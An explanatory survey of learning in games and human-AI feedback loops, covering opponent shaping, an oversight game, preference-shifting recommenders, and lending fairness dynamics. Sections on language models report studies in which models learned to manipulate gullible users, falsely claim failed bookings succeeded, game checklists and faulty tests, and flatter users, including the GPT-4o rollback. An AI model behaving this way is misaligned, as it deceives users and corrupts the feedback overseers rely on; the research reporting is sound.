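*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a fast test for whether a given cycle of play is stable. Abbadi and colleagues use a preference graph, which has a point for each combination of actions and an arrow for each change of action that leaves the player who makes it no worse off. If no arrow leads out of the set of combinations formed from a subset of each player's actions, play that starts close enough to that set converges to it. In the driving game, no arrow leads away from the combination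 where the car yields and drivers cut in, so that outcome is stable.

Abbadi and colleagues also show that the arrows are not always enough, by constructing a three-player game in which no arrow leads out of a set of combinations, yet learners drift away from it. The drift depends on how much the players prefer one outcome to another. Rock-paper-scissors is a simpler example. Suppose two players start with the same unequal mix of all three moves and learn by replicator dynamics. If a win is worth 2 and a loss −1, they spiral in towards equal mixing. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −2, they spiral outwards until they play almost nothing but one move, then almost nothing but another. Yet the players rank the outcomes the same way in both games. A designer who knows only how people rank outcomes, and picks reward numbers to match, may therefore be unknowingly choosing the long-run behaviour.

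### How learning speed decides who leads

When learners adapt at different speeds, a slow learner can become the Stackelberg leader without announcing its strategy, because a faster learner will already have responded by the time the slow one evaluates its latest choice.

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested this with people. Participants moved a cursor to choose a number h while a machine chose a number m. A bar on the screen showed the human's cost, and the instruction was to keep the bar as small as possible. The machine's choice was hidden. The costs were

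human: h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine: m²/2 − hm + h²

These formulas give four outcomes that the experiments could tell apart:

| Outcome | h | m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, human leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
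| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

(With consistent conjectures, each side correctly predicts how the other responds to it and chooses its best policy accordingly.)

In the first experiment, 20 people each played 14 trials of 40 seconds. The machine reduced its own cost by gradient descent at one of seven speeds. At speed 0 it stayed at −0.2, so the human's cost was lowest at h = −0.2, the Nash equilibrium. At speed 1 it copied the human's number at once, so the human's cost became 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2, the Stackelberg equilibrium. People's choices shifted as predicted. At the slowest speed they differed significantly from the Stackelberg value but not from the Nash value, and at the fastest speed they differed significantly from the Nash value but not from the Stackelberg value.

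Speed alone would not have produced this shift, because, as Chasnov and colleagues point out, two players who both use plain gradient descent have the same fixed points at any speeds. The slower player also has to notice that the other responds. These participants could notice this because they moved the cursor and watched the bar after the machine had reacted.

A follow-up study suggests that people can easily lose this advantage. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar game with 30 people in each version and again found that a faster machine moved play towards the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. In one version, participants also saw the costs of nearby choices, and this moved play back towards the Nash equilibrium. This is probably because the displayed costs were accurate only for the machine's current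 action, so people who followed them were ignoring how the machine would respond.

### Machines that learn how people respond

In Chasnov and colleagues' other two experiments, the machine had more foresight. It chose a policy, a linear rule for responding to h, and revised the rule after every pair of trials. Each experiment had 20 new participants and 10 rounds of revision.

In one of them, the machine estimated how people responded to a small change in its rule and then chose the best rule given that estimate. The slopes of its rules moved significantly towards the consistent-conjectures outcome, but the shift in the actions was not significant. More foresight raised the machine's cost, because the people were also adapting.

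In the other experiment, the machine used the rule m = Lh, compared its own costs at two slightly different values of L, and then moved L in the direction that lowered its cost. L started at 1, where the human's best choice is h = 0.2. At L = 5/11, the human's best choice is h = 0, which is also best for the machine. After 10 rounds, the machine's costs were not significantly different from the lowest possible, although its values of L had not fully reached 5/11. The participants were still choosing well given what the screen showed them, and the machine never had to work out what they wanted.

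With only 20 people, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that play matched the prediction exactly, but play clearly moved from one outcome to another. The participants were also minimising a cost that the researchers had assigned, whereas people's own goals are less precise and can change.

### Opponent shaping

The machine that adjusted its slope was using a simple form of opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour changes what another agent learns to do.

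In the game with the product xy, shaping can turn the outward spiral into an inward one. The first player knows that the second is about to subtract 0.1x from y, so it tries to raise x(y − 0.1x) instead of xy. The second player reasons the same way and tries to lower (x + 0.1y)y. With steps of 0.1, each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about 0.985, so 22% of the original distance remains after 100 rounds.

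Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, an early method of this type, in 2018 and tested it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting no matter what the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary learners usually end up defecting. LOLA learners often learn to return cooperation for cooperation, because each takes into account that defecting now will teach the other to defect. LOLA requires the other agent's parameters, or an estimate of them, and second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. A later method, Advantage Alignment, avoids both requirements. It makes an agent more likely to take actions that benefit the other when past play has gone well for the agent, and less likely when it has gone badly. The agent still has to estimate what the other agent values.

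These methods do not require the other side to benefit, and an agent that anticipates how others learn can exploit a partner that does not. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs against a neural network that imitated people's choices in simple laboratory tasks, and the programs could then steer the choices of real people. Chasnov (2024), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, warns that highly capable AI systems may find ways to influence people without those people noticing.

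Whether shaping counts as exploitation can depend on the point of comparison. In the experiment with the adjustable slope, people's predicted cost rose from 0.080 when they led to 0.096 when the machine took control, which left them worse off. But they were still better off than at the Nash equilibrium, where neither side anticipates the other and their predicted cost would have been 0.144.

### When learners share a potential

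Learning works much better in a Markov potential game, which is a Markov game with a function Φ of all players' policies, called the potential. When one player alone changes its policy, its own value changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Every improvement by a single player therefore raises Φ, so a sequence of such improvements cannot return to where it began. If all players follow their own policy gradients in small enough steps, they reach an approximate Nash equilibrium.

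The simplest potential game is a team whose members all receive the same reward. Many congestion games also have a potential, including the two-road game, but that game becomes chaotic in heavy traffic because the commuters all move at once and their steps are so large that they overshoot. The convergence result also does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the coordination game, which is also a potential game, they can settle on the worse habit.

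### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) use a potential function to work out when an AI agent's preference for acting alone is safe for the person supervising it. In each state, the agent chooses to play (act on its own) or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. The agent's action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can approve the action, replace it or shut the agent down.

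If the game is a Markov potential game, the human's value is Φ + U, where Φ is the potential and U depends on the agent's policy but not on the human's. The theorem also assumes that U does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing in one state (the "ask-burden" assumption), which means the human gets no separate benefit from being consulted. Then a switch that does not lower the agent's value cannot lower the human's.

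To follow the proof, suppose the switch raises the agent's value by 2. Because only the agent has changed its policy, Φ also rises by 2. The human's value rises by 2 plus the change in U, which is at least zero by assumption. If the human had valued the consultation itself at 3, U would have fallen by 3 and the human would have lost 1.

The result follows mostly from these assumptions. The easiest way to satisfy them is to give the agent and the human the same reward, but then whatever benefits one benefits the other by definition. Overman and Bayati also give approximate versions. If the two values never differ by more than δ, the human gains whenever the agent gains more than 2δ. If each player's reward is a shared reward plus a private part of size at most κ, a switch that does not lower the agent's value can lower the human's by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). For κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound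 is 4, while a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 100.

Overman and Bayati tested a shared reward in a simulated 15-by-15 grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal, froze its policy and then forbade a quarter of the open squares. The shared reward subtracted 50 for entering a forbidden square, 0.1 when the agent asked the human, 0.05 when the human oversaw, and a small amount for each step. The simulated human could only replace an unsafe move with a random safe one. After 10,000 rounds of learning, the agent asked near forbidden squares, the human oversaw there, and violations had fallen to zero. The agent still reached the goal, but by a less efficient route.

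The safety theorem covers only the pair of policies with the highest shared reward, but learning is guaranteed only to reach some Nash equilibrium, which may be unsafe. Suppose the agent always plays and the human always trusts. If only the agent changes and starts asking, the unsafe action still goes ahead because the human trusts it. If only the human changes and starts overseeing, the action still goes ahead because the human cannot stop an agent that does not ask. Either change lowers the shared reward without preventing the action, so neither side has a reason to make it. The simulation did not end in this equilibrium, but the theorem does not rule it out.

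### Several controllers, one system

Learners can also affect each other through a shared physical state. Suppose the error in a room's temperature, meaning its difference from the target, would grow by 10% a minute without control. A heating controller that subtracts 1.1 times the current error removes it in one step. But two such controllers acting at once make the room unstable, because an error of 1 becomes 1.1 − 2.2 = −1.1, then 1.21, and its size keeps growing without limit.

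*Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (Barakat, Lazarsfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies systems of this type, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and all the agents' actions, plus a disturbance. The disturbances can be adversarial but must be bounded. Each agent has its own convex costs, which may change over time. The agents start with feedback laws that keep the system stable, know how their own actions affect it and can see its full state. Each agent then uses gradient descent to learn how to correct for recent disturbances.

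Barakat and colleagues proved an upper bound on each agent's regret that grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds. Running the system 100 times as long therefore cuts the bound on average regret per round to about a tenth. If the agents see only the state, the bound also grows with the square of the number of agents. If they also see the combined effect of the others' actions, it grows in proportion to the number of agents, or barely grows with that number if the costs meet an extra condition.

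This regret, too, does not account for how the other agents would have responded to a different policy. A result about the group as a whole requires all agents to have the same costs. The game then has a potential that shifts over time, and if the costs and disturbances change slowly, the agents stay close to its moving equilibrium on average. When their costs differ, each agent can have low regret while the group never approaches an equilibrium.

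## When does a learner gain by changing the people it serves?

People also learn from the systems they use, which can change what they want. A system whose reward depends on what people want can score higher either by serving them better or by making them easier to please. For example, a news site rewarded for predicting clicks can learn its readers' interests, or it can narrow those interests until they are easy to predict.

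A system can have an incentive to change people without acting on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the learner's score, revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. The news site may have an incentive to drive away readers who are hard to predict, yet never learn to do so because its training does not connect its recommendations with later changes in readership.

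### Preferences that are part of the model

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP to people whose preferences change. Its dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds a variable θ, which here describes the person and not the learner's model. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), and the transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state and the person's next θ. The variable covers anything that affects the person's judgement, including beliefs and moods, and "preferences" is shorthand for all of it.

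An ordinary MDP has one reward function, so "the best policy" has a clear meaning. In a DR-MDP, the same step can be good under one θ and bad under another, so someone has to decide which θ to judge it by.

Suppose a site shows a viewer two videos. The viewer starts out preferring news, but each video turns the viewer into a fan of that kind of video. The table shows how much each kind of fan values each video.

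| Video | News fan | Gossip fan | Conspiracy fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Gossip | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Conspiracy | −10 | −10 | 10 |

The total for a plan depends on whether the viewer's initial, current or final preferences judge it.

| Plan | Initial | Current | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| News twice | **8** | 8 | 8 |
| Gossip twice | 4 | **9** | 14 |
| Conspiracy twice | −20 | 0 | **20** |

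No mixed plan beats the best score in any column. Judged by current preferences, the first gossip video loses 2 compared with news, but the second gains 3. Judged by final preferences, the site should show conspiracy videos, because the viewer's original dislike of them no longer counts.

### Eight standards for the same system

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment for such cases. Several of these notions refer to what the person's preferences would have been if the system had done nothing.

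| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Can still cause unwanted influence, and gives no credit for improving on that path |
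| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at each step, ignoring later steps | Allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | The designer may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Often allows only inaction |

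Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come closest to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them.

A system that ignores changes in people's preferences can still cause them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he dislikes the life by then. An assistant that optimizes natural shifts reward or myopic reward does the same.

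Another pair of examples shows why a better formula may not help. Bob gives a score of 10 when a system leaves him alone and −100 when it exposes him to conspiracy theories. Exposure turns him into a believer, who gives −100 for being left alone and 100 for more exposure. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with "tired" and "energised" in place of "sceptic" and "believer". Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might approve of nudging Diana. A formula that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike. Under the constrained standard and ParetoUD, the system does nothing in either case, which protects Bob but doesn't help Diana.

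Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and invented, so they prove that each standard can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without settling the theory. Their model covers only one person at a time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question to whole populations, where social ties and differences between people also matter.

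### Baselines, planning horizons and consent

One possible remedy is to penalise a system for moving users' preferences away from a baseline. Carroll and other researchers tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Without a penalty, the recommender scored 7.49 by the preferences it had induced, but −0.08 by users' initial preferences and −1.09 by those they would have had under random recommendations. With the penalty, the three scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Users' current satisfaction fell by about 30%, but the recommendations suited their initial preferences and those they would have had under random recommendations much better. However, the designer has to estimate the baseline, and a penalty on all change also discourages changes that people would welcome.

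Another remedy is to shorten the planning horizon. Over two steps, leaving Bob alone earns 20 by his current preferences and exposing him earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, so a system that plans three steps ahead will turn him into a believer. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than any policy could achieve without it, changing the person becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough, because the initial loss is fixed while the gain recurs at every step. If Bob the believer valued exposure at 11 instead of 100, exposing him would earn more than leaving him alone over any horizon longer than 111 steps.

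Short horizons have the opposite weakness. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust later, so a system that optimizes only the next step will use it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

*MONA* (2025) trains an agent to maximise only the reward for its next action, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Because the agent gets no credit for what actually happens later, training does not teach it multi-step schemes. It could still learn single actions that mislead the overseer, and the overseer has to foresee long-term effects.

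A system could also ask people for consent. This might distinguish Bob from Diana, since she may agree to be nudged while he refuses to be exposed. A DR-MDP cannot represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions do not evaluate changes from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such evaluations. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that people should endorse changes on reflection and that a system's influence should be bounded, with stricter requirements for more influential systems.

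But the answer may depend on when the system asks. In the two-video example, the news fan values the gossip plan at 4 and the news plan at 8, so would refuse gossip beforehand. The gossip fan values them at 14 and 4, so would approve afterwards. If the system asks only beforehand, a tired Diana can also turn down help she would later be glad of. A yes or no also does not reveal why a preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that designers need to know this, for instance whether the person had thought through the relevant information.

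### Learners that shift their own data

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. They built simple tests of whether a learner would exploit such a shift against its designer's wishes. In one test, cooperating lowers the learner's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The learner is supposed to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect.

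Ordinary learners almost always defected. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With this added, large populations often learned to cooperate, although no single learner was trained to look ahead. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to score better later, so the selection step copied them. Even without selection, Q-learning, a common method, kept cooperating in three of five runs. Because it had mostly cooperated in the past, it tended to be cooperating again when the reward for its earlier cooperation arrived, and it credited that reward to its current action.

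In a simulated news service, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also caused larger changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. This happened only among learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests weaker ones could not exploit the incentive. The researchers built the simulation so that seeing an article always raised interest in its topic, so the result is evidence about training methods and not about real readers.

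Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next one to arrive. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

### Language models trained for approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations. Other language models played the users. In a therapy setting, some users gave good ratings to responses that encouraged harmful wishes such as drug use. When all users rated this way, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage such wishes, despite its earlier safety training.

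When only 2% of users could be won over like this, the model learned to recognise them and gave the others appropriate advice. This policy maximises the reward, since encouraging everyone would lose approval from the other 98%. In the main version, the users' descriptions contained hints that they were gullible, but the result held with other cues.

The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In a travel-booking task, it stopped the model from falsely telling users that a failed booking had gone through, but the model learned to talk them out of the trip instead.

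In these simulations, the models clearly learned to win users' approval, but there is less evidence that they learned to change what users want. Training covered conversations of only one or two turns, and attempts with up to ten were too unstable to show more. The closest case involved users who were undecided about, for example, trying smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and rated its later answers more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic.

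Competition for an audience can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The models did this even when told to be truthful.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a test on real users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which responses users would mark with a heart, then varied how much weight it had in the chatbot's training.

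| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give hearts at the end of a chat. The most heavily trained model learned to exploit this flaw in the signal and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. The test did not measure whether the users' preferences changed.

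### Feedback loops without retraining

A language model can also adapt to feedback within a single task, without any change to its parameters. In 2024, Pan and colleagues called the harmful version "in-context reward hacking". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sees how its earlier posts performed and may make new ones more toxic to get more engagement. The incentive comes from the feedback loop between the agent and its audience, so testing single responses can miss it.

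Later experiments confirm that models can behave this way, mostly in tasks where the feedback comes from a program. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) showed models their scores and asked them to reflect and try again. The models found ways to game the tasks, such as editing a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They almost never found these in a single attempt. But gaming was the only way to get a high score in these tasks, so the results do not show how often models would do it when honest work could also score well.

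*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) used the same language model to write and score essays. As the model revised the essays, its scores diverged from those of human judges. In *COBALT* (2026), models could revise their code but not the tests, some of which were wrong. Even recent models often abandoned correct programs to satisfy the faulty tests. Training on examples with wrong feedback reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

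### What real users reward

A live experiment with real users suggests that the incentive also exists outside simulations, because the same AI behaviour changed people's views and earned better ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who talked to a sycophantic AI, one that flatters and agrees too readily, rated its responses 0.38 points higher and their likelihood of returning 0.51 points higher. They also became 1.06 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.51 points less willing to repair the conflict they had discussed.

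*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to find those that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common problem, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages the chatbot had written, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

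Training a system on those ratings would reward it for producing more such conversations. Sharma and colleagues also found that a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher. They saw the rate of potentially harmful conversations rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not determine why. For example, the mix of users giving feedback may have changed.

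### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

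The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

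Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because its other evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision. The user trial had the same weakness as the training signal, since both favoured answers that users liked at the time. Choosing a version by its ratings is also a selection step, like the one that revealed hidden incentives in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

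The sycophantic behaviour is well documented, and user ratings gave the model an incentive for it. But OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Nothing in its account suggests that the model was planning to change what users wanted, and training on immediate approval would be enough to produce flattery.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should discourage flattery that users come to regret. But Carroll and colleagues' result on planning horizons implies that it could also reward lasting changes that make users easier to satisfy.

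## Can a policy steer a population towards a better state?

People's responses to a policy can also be useful. A bank's lending rules affect how many people become able to repay a loan, so the bank or its regulator could choose rules that raise that number or close a gap between groups.

*Unintended Selection* (Raab and Liu, 2021) models this case. Some applicants are qualified, meaning they would repay a loan. The bank cannot see who is qualified, so it accepts everyone whose credit score is above a threshold. Each applicant belongs to a group and decides whether to become qualified by looking at how others in that group have fared.

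The groups differ only in size and in how many of their members are qualified at the start. The spread of scores among qualified people is the same in every group, as is the spread among unqualified people. Raab's dissertation explains that this lets the model account for lasting gaps without assuming that some groups are inherently different.

### Copying what pays

Raab and Liu's main simulation uses these payoffs for applicants:

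| | Bank accepts | Bank rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Qualified** | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Unqualified** | 5.5 | 0.1 |

The best outcome for an applicant is therefore to get a loan without being able to repay it.

Let s be the share of a group that is qualified, Q the average payoff of its qualified members and N that of the others. Suppose each person copies someone in the group, and is more likely to copy people with higher payoffs, in exact proportion. The share who copy a qualified person is then the qualified members' share of the group's total payoff:

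s′ = sQ/(sQ + (1 − s)N)

This is the replicator dynamics in discrete time. Equivalently, each round multiplies the odds of being qualified, s/(1 − s), by Q/N.

Suppose half of a group is qualified, and the bank accepts 80% of its qualified applicants and 30% of the others. Then Q = 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and N = 0.3 × 5.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 1.72. The new qualified share is 0.9/(0.9 + 1.72), or about 34%. If the bank instead accepts only 60% and 10%, Q is 0.8 and N is 0.64. The share then rises to about 56%, because stricter lending hurts unqualified people more than it hurts qualified people.

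### Where a group settles

The bank has payoffs too. Accepting a qualified applicant instead of rejecting them gains it 1.25, and accepting an unqualified one loses it 1. It therefore accepts anyone whose odds of being qualified are above 0.8. At any given score, an applicant from a more qualified group is more likely to be qualified, so the bank sets a lower threshold for that group. In the simulation, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for qualified people and −1 for the others. The most profitable threshold is then

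θ = ½ ln(0.8(1 − s)/s)

A group stops changing when Q = N, which can happen at no more than two thresholds. To see why, suppose the bank raises its threshold slightly. Each qualified person who loses a loan as a result is worse off by 0.5, and each unqualified person by 5.4, so Q − N changes at the rate 5.4q₀(θ) − 0.5q₁(θ), where q₁ and q₀ are the densities of scores among qualified and unqualified people. Since q₁/q₀ rises with the score, this rate can change sign only once, from positive to negative. Q − N therefore has a single peak and equals zero at most twice. Raab and Liu proved that only the lower of the two thresholds can be stable.

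These payoffs give only one such threshold, at about 0.03, where 43% of the group is qualified. If the qualified share rises above 43%, the bank lowers its threshold, more unqualified people get loans, and the share falls back. If it drops below 43%, the bank becomes stricter and the share recovers. A group in which everyone or no one is qualified also stays as it is, since there is nobody different to copy, but any small change would move it towards 43%.

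### Fairness rules that keep the gap open

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of the first and 20% of the second are qualified. A bank that simply maximises its profit accepts 91% of the qualified applicants in the first group but only 66% of those in the second.

Many people would call this unfair, and two common rules forbid it. Demographic parity requires the bank to accept the same share of each group. Equalised odds requires it to accept the same share of each group's qualified applicants and the same share of each group's unqualified applicants. The table shows the percentage qualified in each group if, in each round, the bank takes the most profitable option that the rule allows.

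| Rule | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 20 | 50, 34 | 46, 40 | 43, 43 |
| Equalised odds | 60, 20 | 62, 21 | 63, 22 | 63, 22 |
| Demographic parity | 60, 20 | 74, 12 | 83, 5 | 88, 0 |

Without a rule, the gap closes because the bank is stricter with the group that is behind, and strictness encourages people to qualify.

Equalised odds preserves the gap between the groups almost exactly. Scores mean the same thing in both groups, so the bank can satisfy the rule only by using the same threshold for both. Q and N are then the same in both groups, and each round multiplies both groups' odds by the same number. The first group's odds start at 1.5 and the second's at 0.25, so the first group's odds remain six times as high in every round.

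Demographic parity widens the gap. To accept 44% of each group, the bank has to raise the first group's threshold to 0.51 and lower the second's to −0.52. It then accepts 31% of the second group's unqualified applicants, compared with 7% of the first group's. Staying unqualified becomes more attractive in the second group, so the bank has to adjust the thresholds even more in the next round. Raab describes this as a subsidy that grows over time and unintentionally selects for people who are not qualified.

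### Payoffs that reverse the result

These results depend heavily on the 5.5 that an unqualified borrower gets. If defaulting were costly and preparing for a loan were worthwhile only when the bank granted it, qualified people might get 1.0 if accepted and 0.2 if rejected, and unqualified people 0.9 and 0.8. The only equilibrium with both kinds of people then has 31% of people qualified, and it is unstable. Raab and Liu's appendix includes a case of this type.

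Without a fairness rule, the group that starts at 60% now rises towards 100%, while the group at 20% falls towards zero because the bank's strictness discourages its members from qualifying. Under equalised odds, the bank bases its common threshold on the average of the two groups, which is 40%. This is above 31%, so both groups rise towards 100% and the gap eventually closes, whereas the same rule preserved the gap in the first example.

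The groups also have to be alike. Suppose the payoffs are the original ones, but qualified people in one group score 0.5 on average instead of 1, perhaps because the score misses some of their income. Unconstrained lending then leaves that group at about 32% and the other at 43%.

Other models also give mixed results. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) describes an earlier one-round lending model by Liu and colleagues, in which fairness constraints sometimes lowered qualification more than unconstrained lending did. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (2024) uses 20 randomly drawn rules for how people's qualifications change. In 7 of the 20 cases, the disparity between groups ended up larger than it began. A regulator therefore needs to know how people respond before it can predict whether a fairness rule will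 narrow or widen a gap.

### A correction that fades

Equalised odds treats equally qualified people alike, while unconstrained lending closes the gap in the main example. Raab and Liu proposed a feedback law that combines some of both. It starts from the most profitable common threshold, θ̄, and shifts each group's threshold slightly in the direction an unconstrained bank would choose. For two groups of equal size,

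θ₁ = θ̄ − k(s₁ − s₂)/(2s₁(1 − s₁))

θ₂ = θ̄ + k(s₁ − s₂)/(2s₂(1 − s₂))

where k sets the strength of the correction.

The denominators come from the replicator dynamics, which can be rewritten as

s′ − s = s(1 − s)(Q − N)/W

where W is the group's average payoff. The factor s(1 − s) means that the same incentive moves an evenly split group more than one in which nearly everyone has made the same choice. Dividing by it makes the two groups move by about the same amount. Near the equilibrium, raising the threshold by 1 would raise Q − N by about 1.14, and W is about 0.92. The correction therefore lowers s₁ by roughly 0.62k(s₁ − s₂) and raises s₂ by the same amount, which shrinks the gap by a fraction of about 1.2k.

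With k = 0.1, the gap should shrink by about 12% a round. If the shares start at 60% and 20%, the bank sets thresholds of 0.01 and 0.22 and accepts 84% of qualified applicants in the first group and 78% in the second. The shares then move to 59% and 24%. The gap is about 11 points after 10 rounds and about 3 after 20. It closes much more slowly than under unconstrained lending, but the bank treats equally qualified people from the two groups much more similarly.

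The correction is proportional to the gap, so it shrinks as the gap closes. When the two groups are equally qualified, both thresholds equal θ̄, which is what an unconstrained bank would choose. Raab calls such an intervention "self-abating", because the bank needs it to reach the equilibrium but not to stay there.

To use this law, the bank must know how many people in each group are qualified. Raab suggests that the bank can measure this in hindsight, but it can do so only for the people it accepted. The bank also needs to know that a higher threshold encourages people to qualify, though it doesn't need to know anyone's exact payoffs. Under the alternative payoffs, a higher threshold discourages them from qualifying, so the same law would widen the gap. Even when the law works, qualified members of the group that started behind have a harder time getting a loan until the gap closes.

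### Learning the response while lending

The bank in these examples does not look ahead. Neither do the institutions in *From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018), which select people without trying to learn how selection changes them. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a lender could learn how borrowers respond while it lends, and then plan for that response.

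Looking ahead can improve results within a few rounds. Suppose the original payoffs apply and a lender wants as many loans as possible to go to qualified people. If half the population is qualified at the start and the lender accepts everyone, qualified people with loans make up 50% of the population in the first round. But unqualified people then earn 5.5 times as much as qualified ones, so this share falls to 15% in the second round and 3% in the third. If the lender instead accepts 60% of qualified applicants and 10% of the others, the shares are 30%, 33% and 37%. The stricter policy's total is slightly lower after two rounds (63 against 65) but much higher after three (100 against 69).

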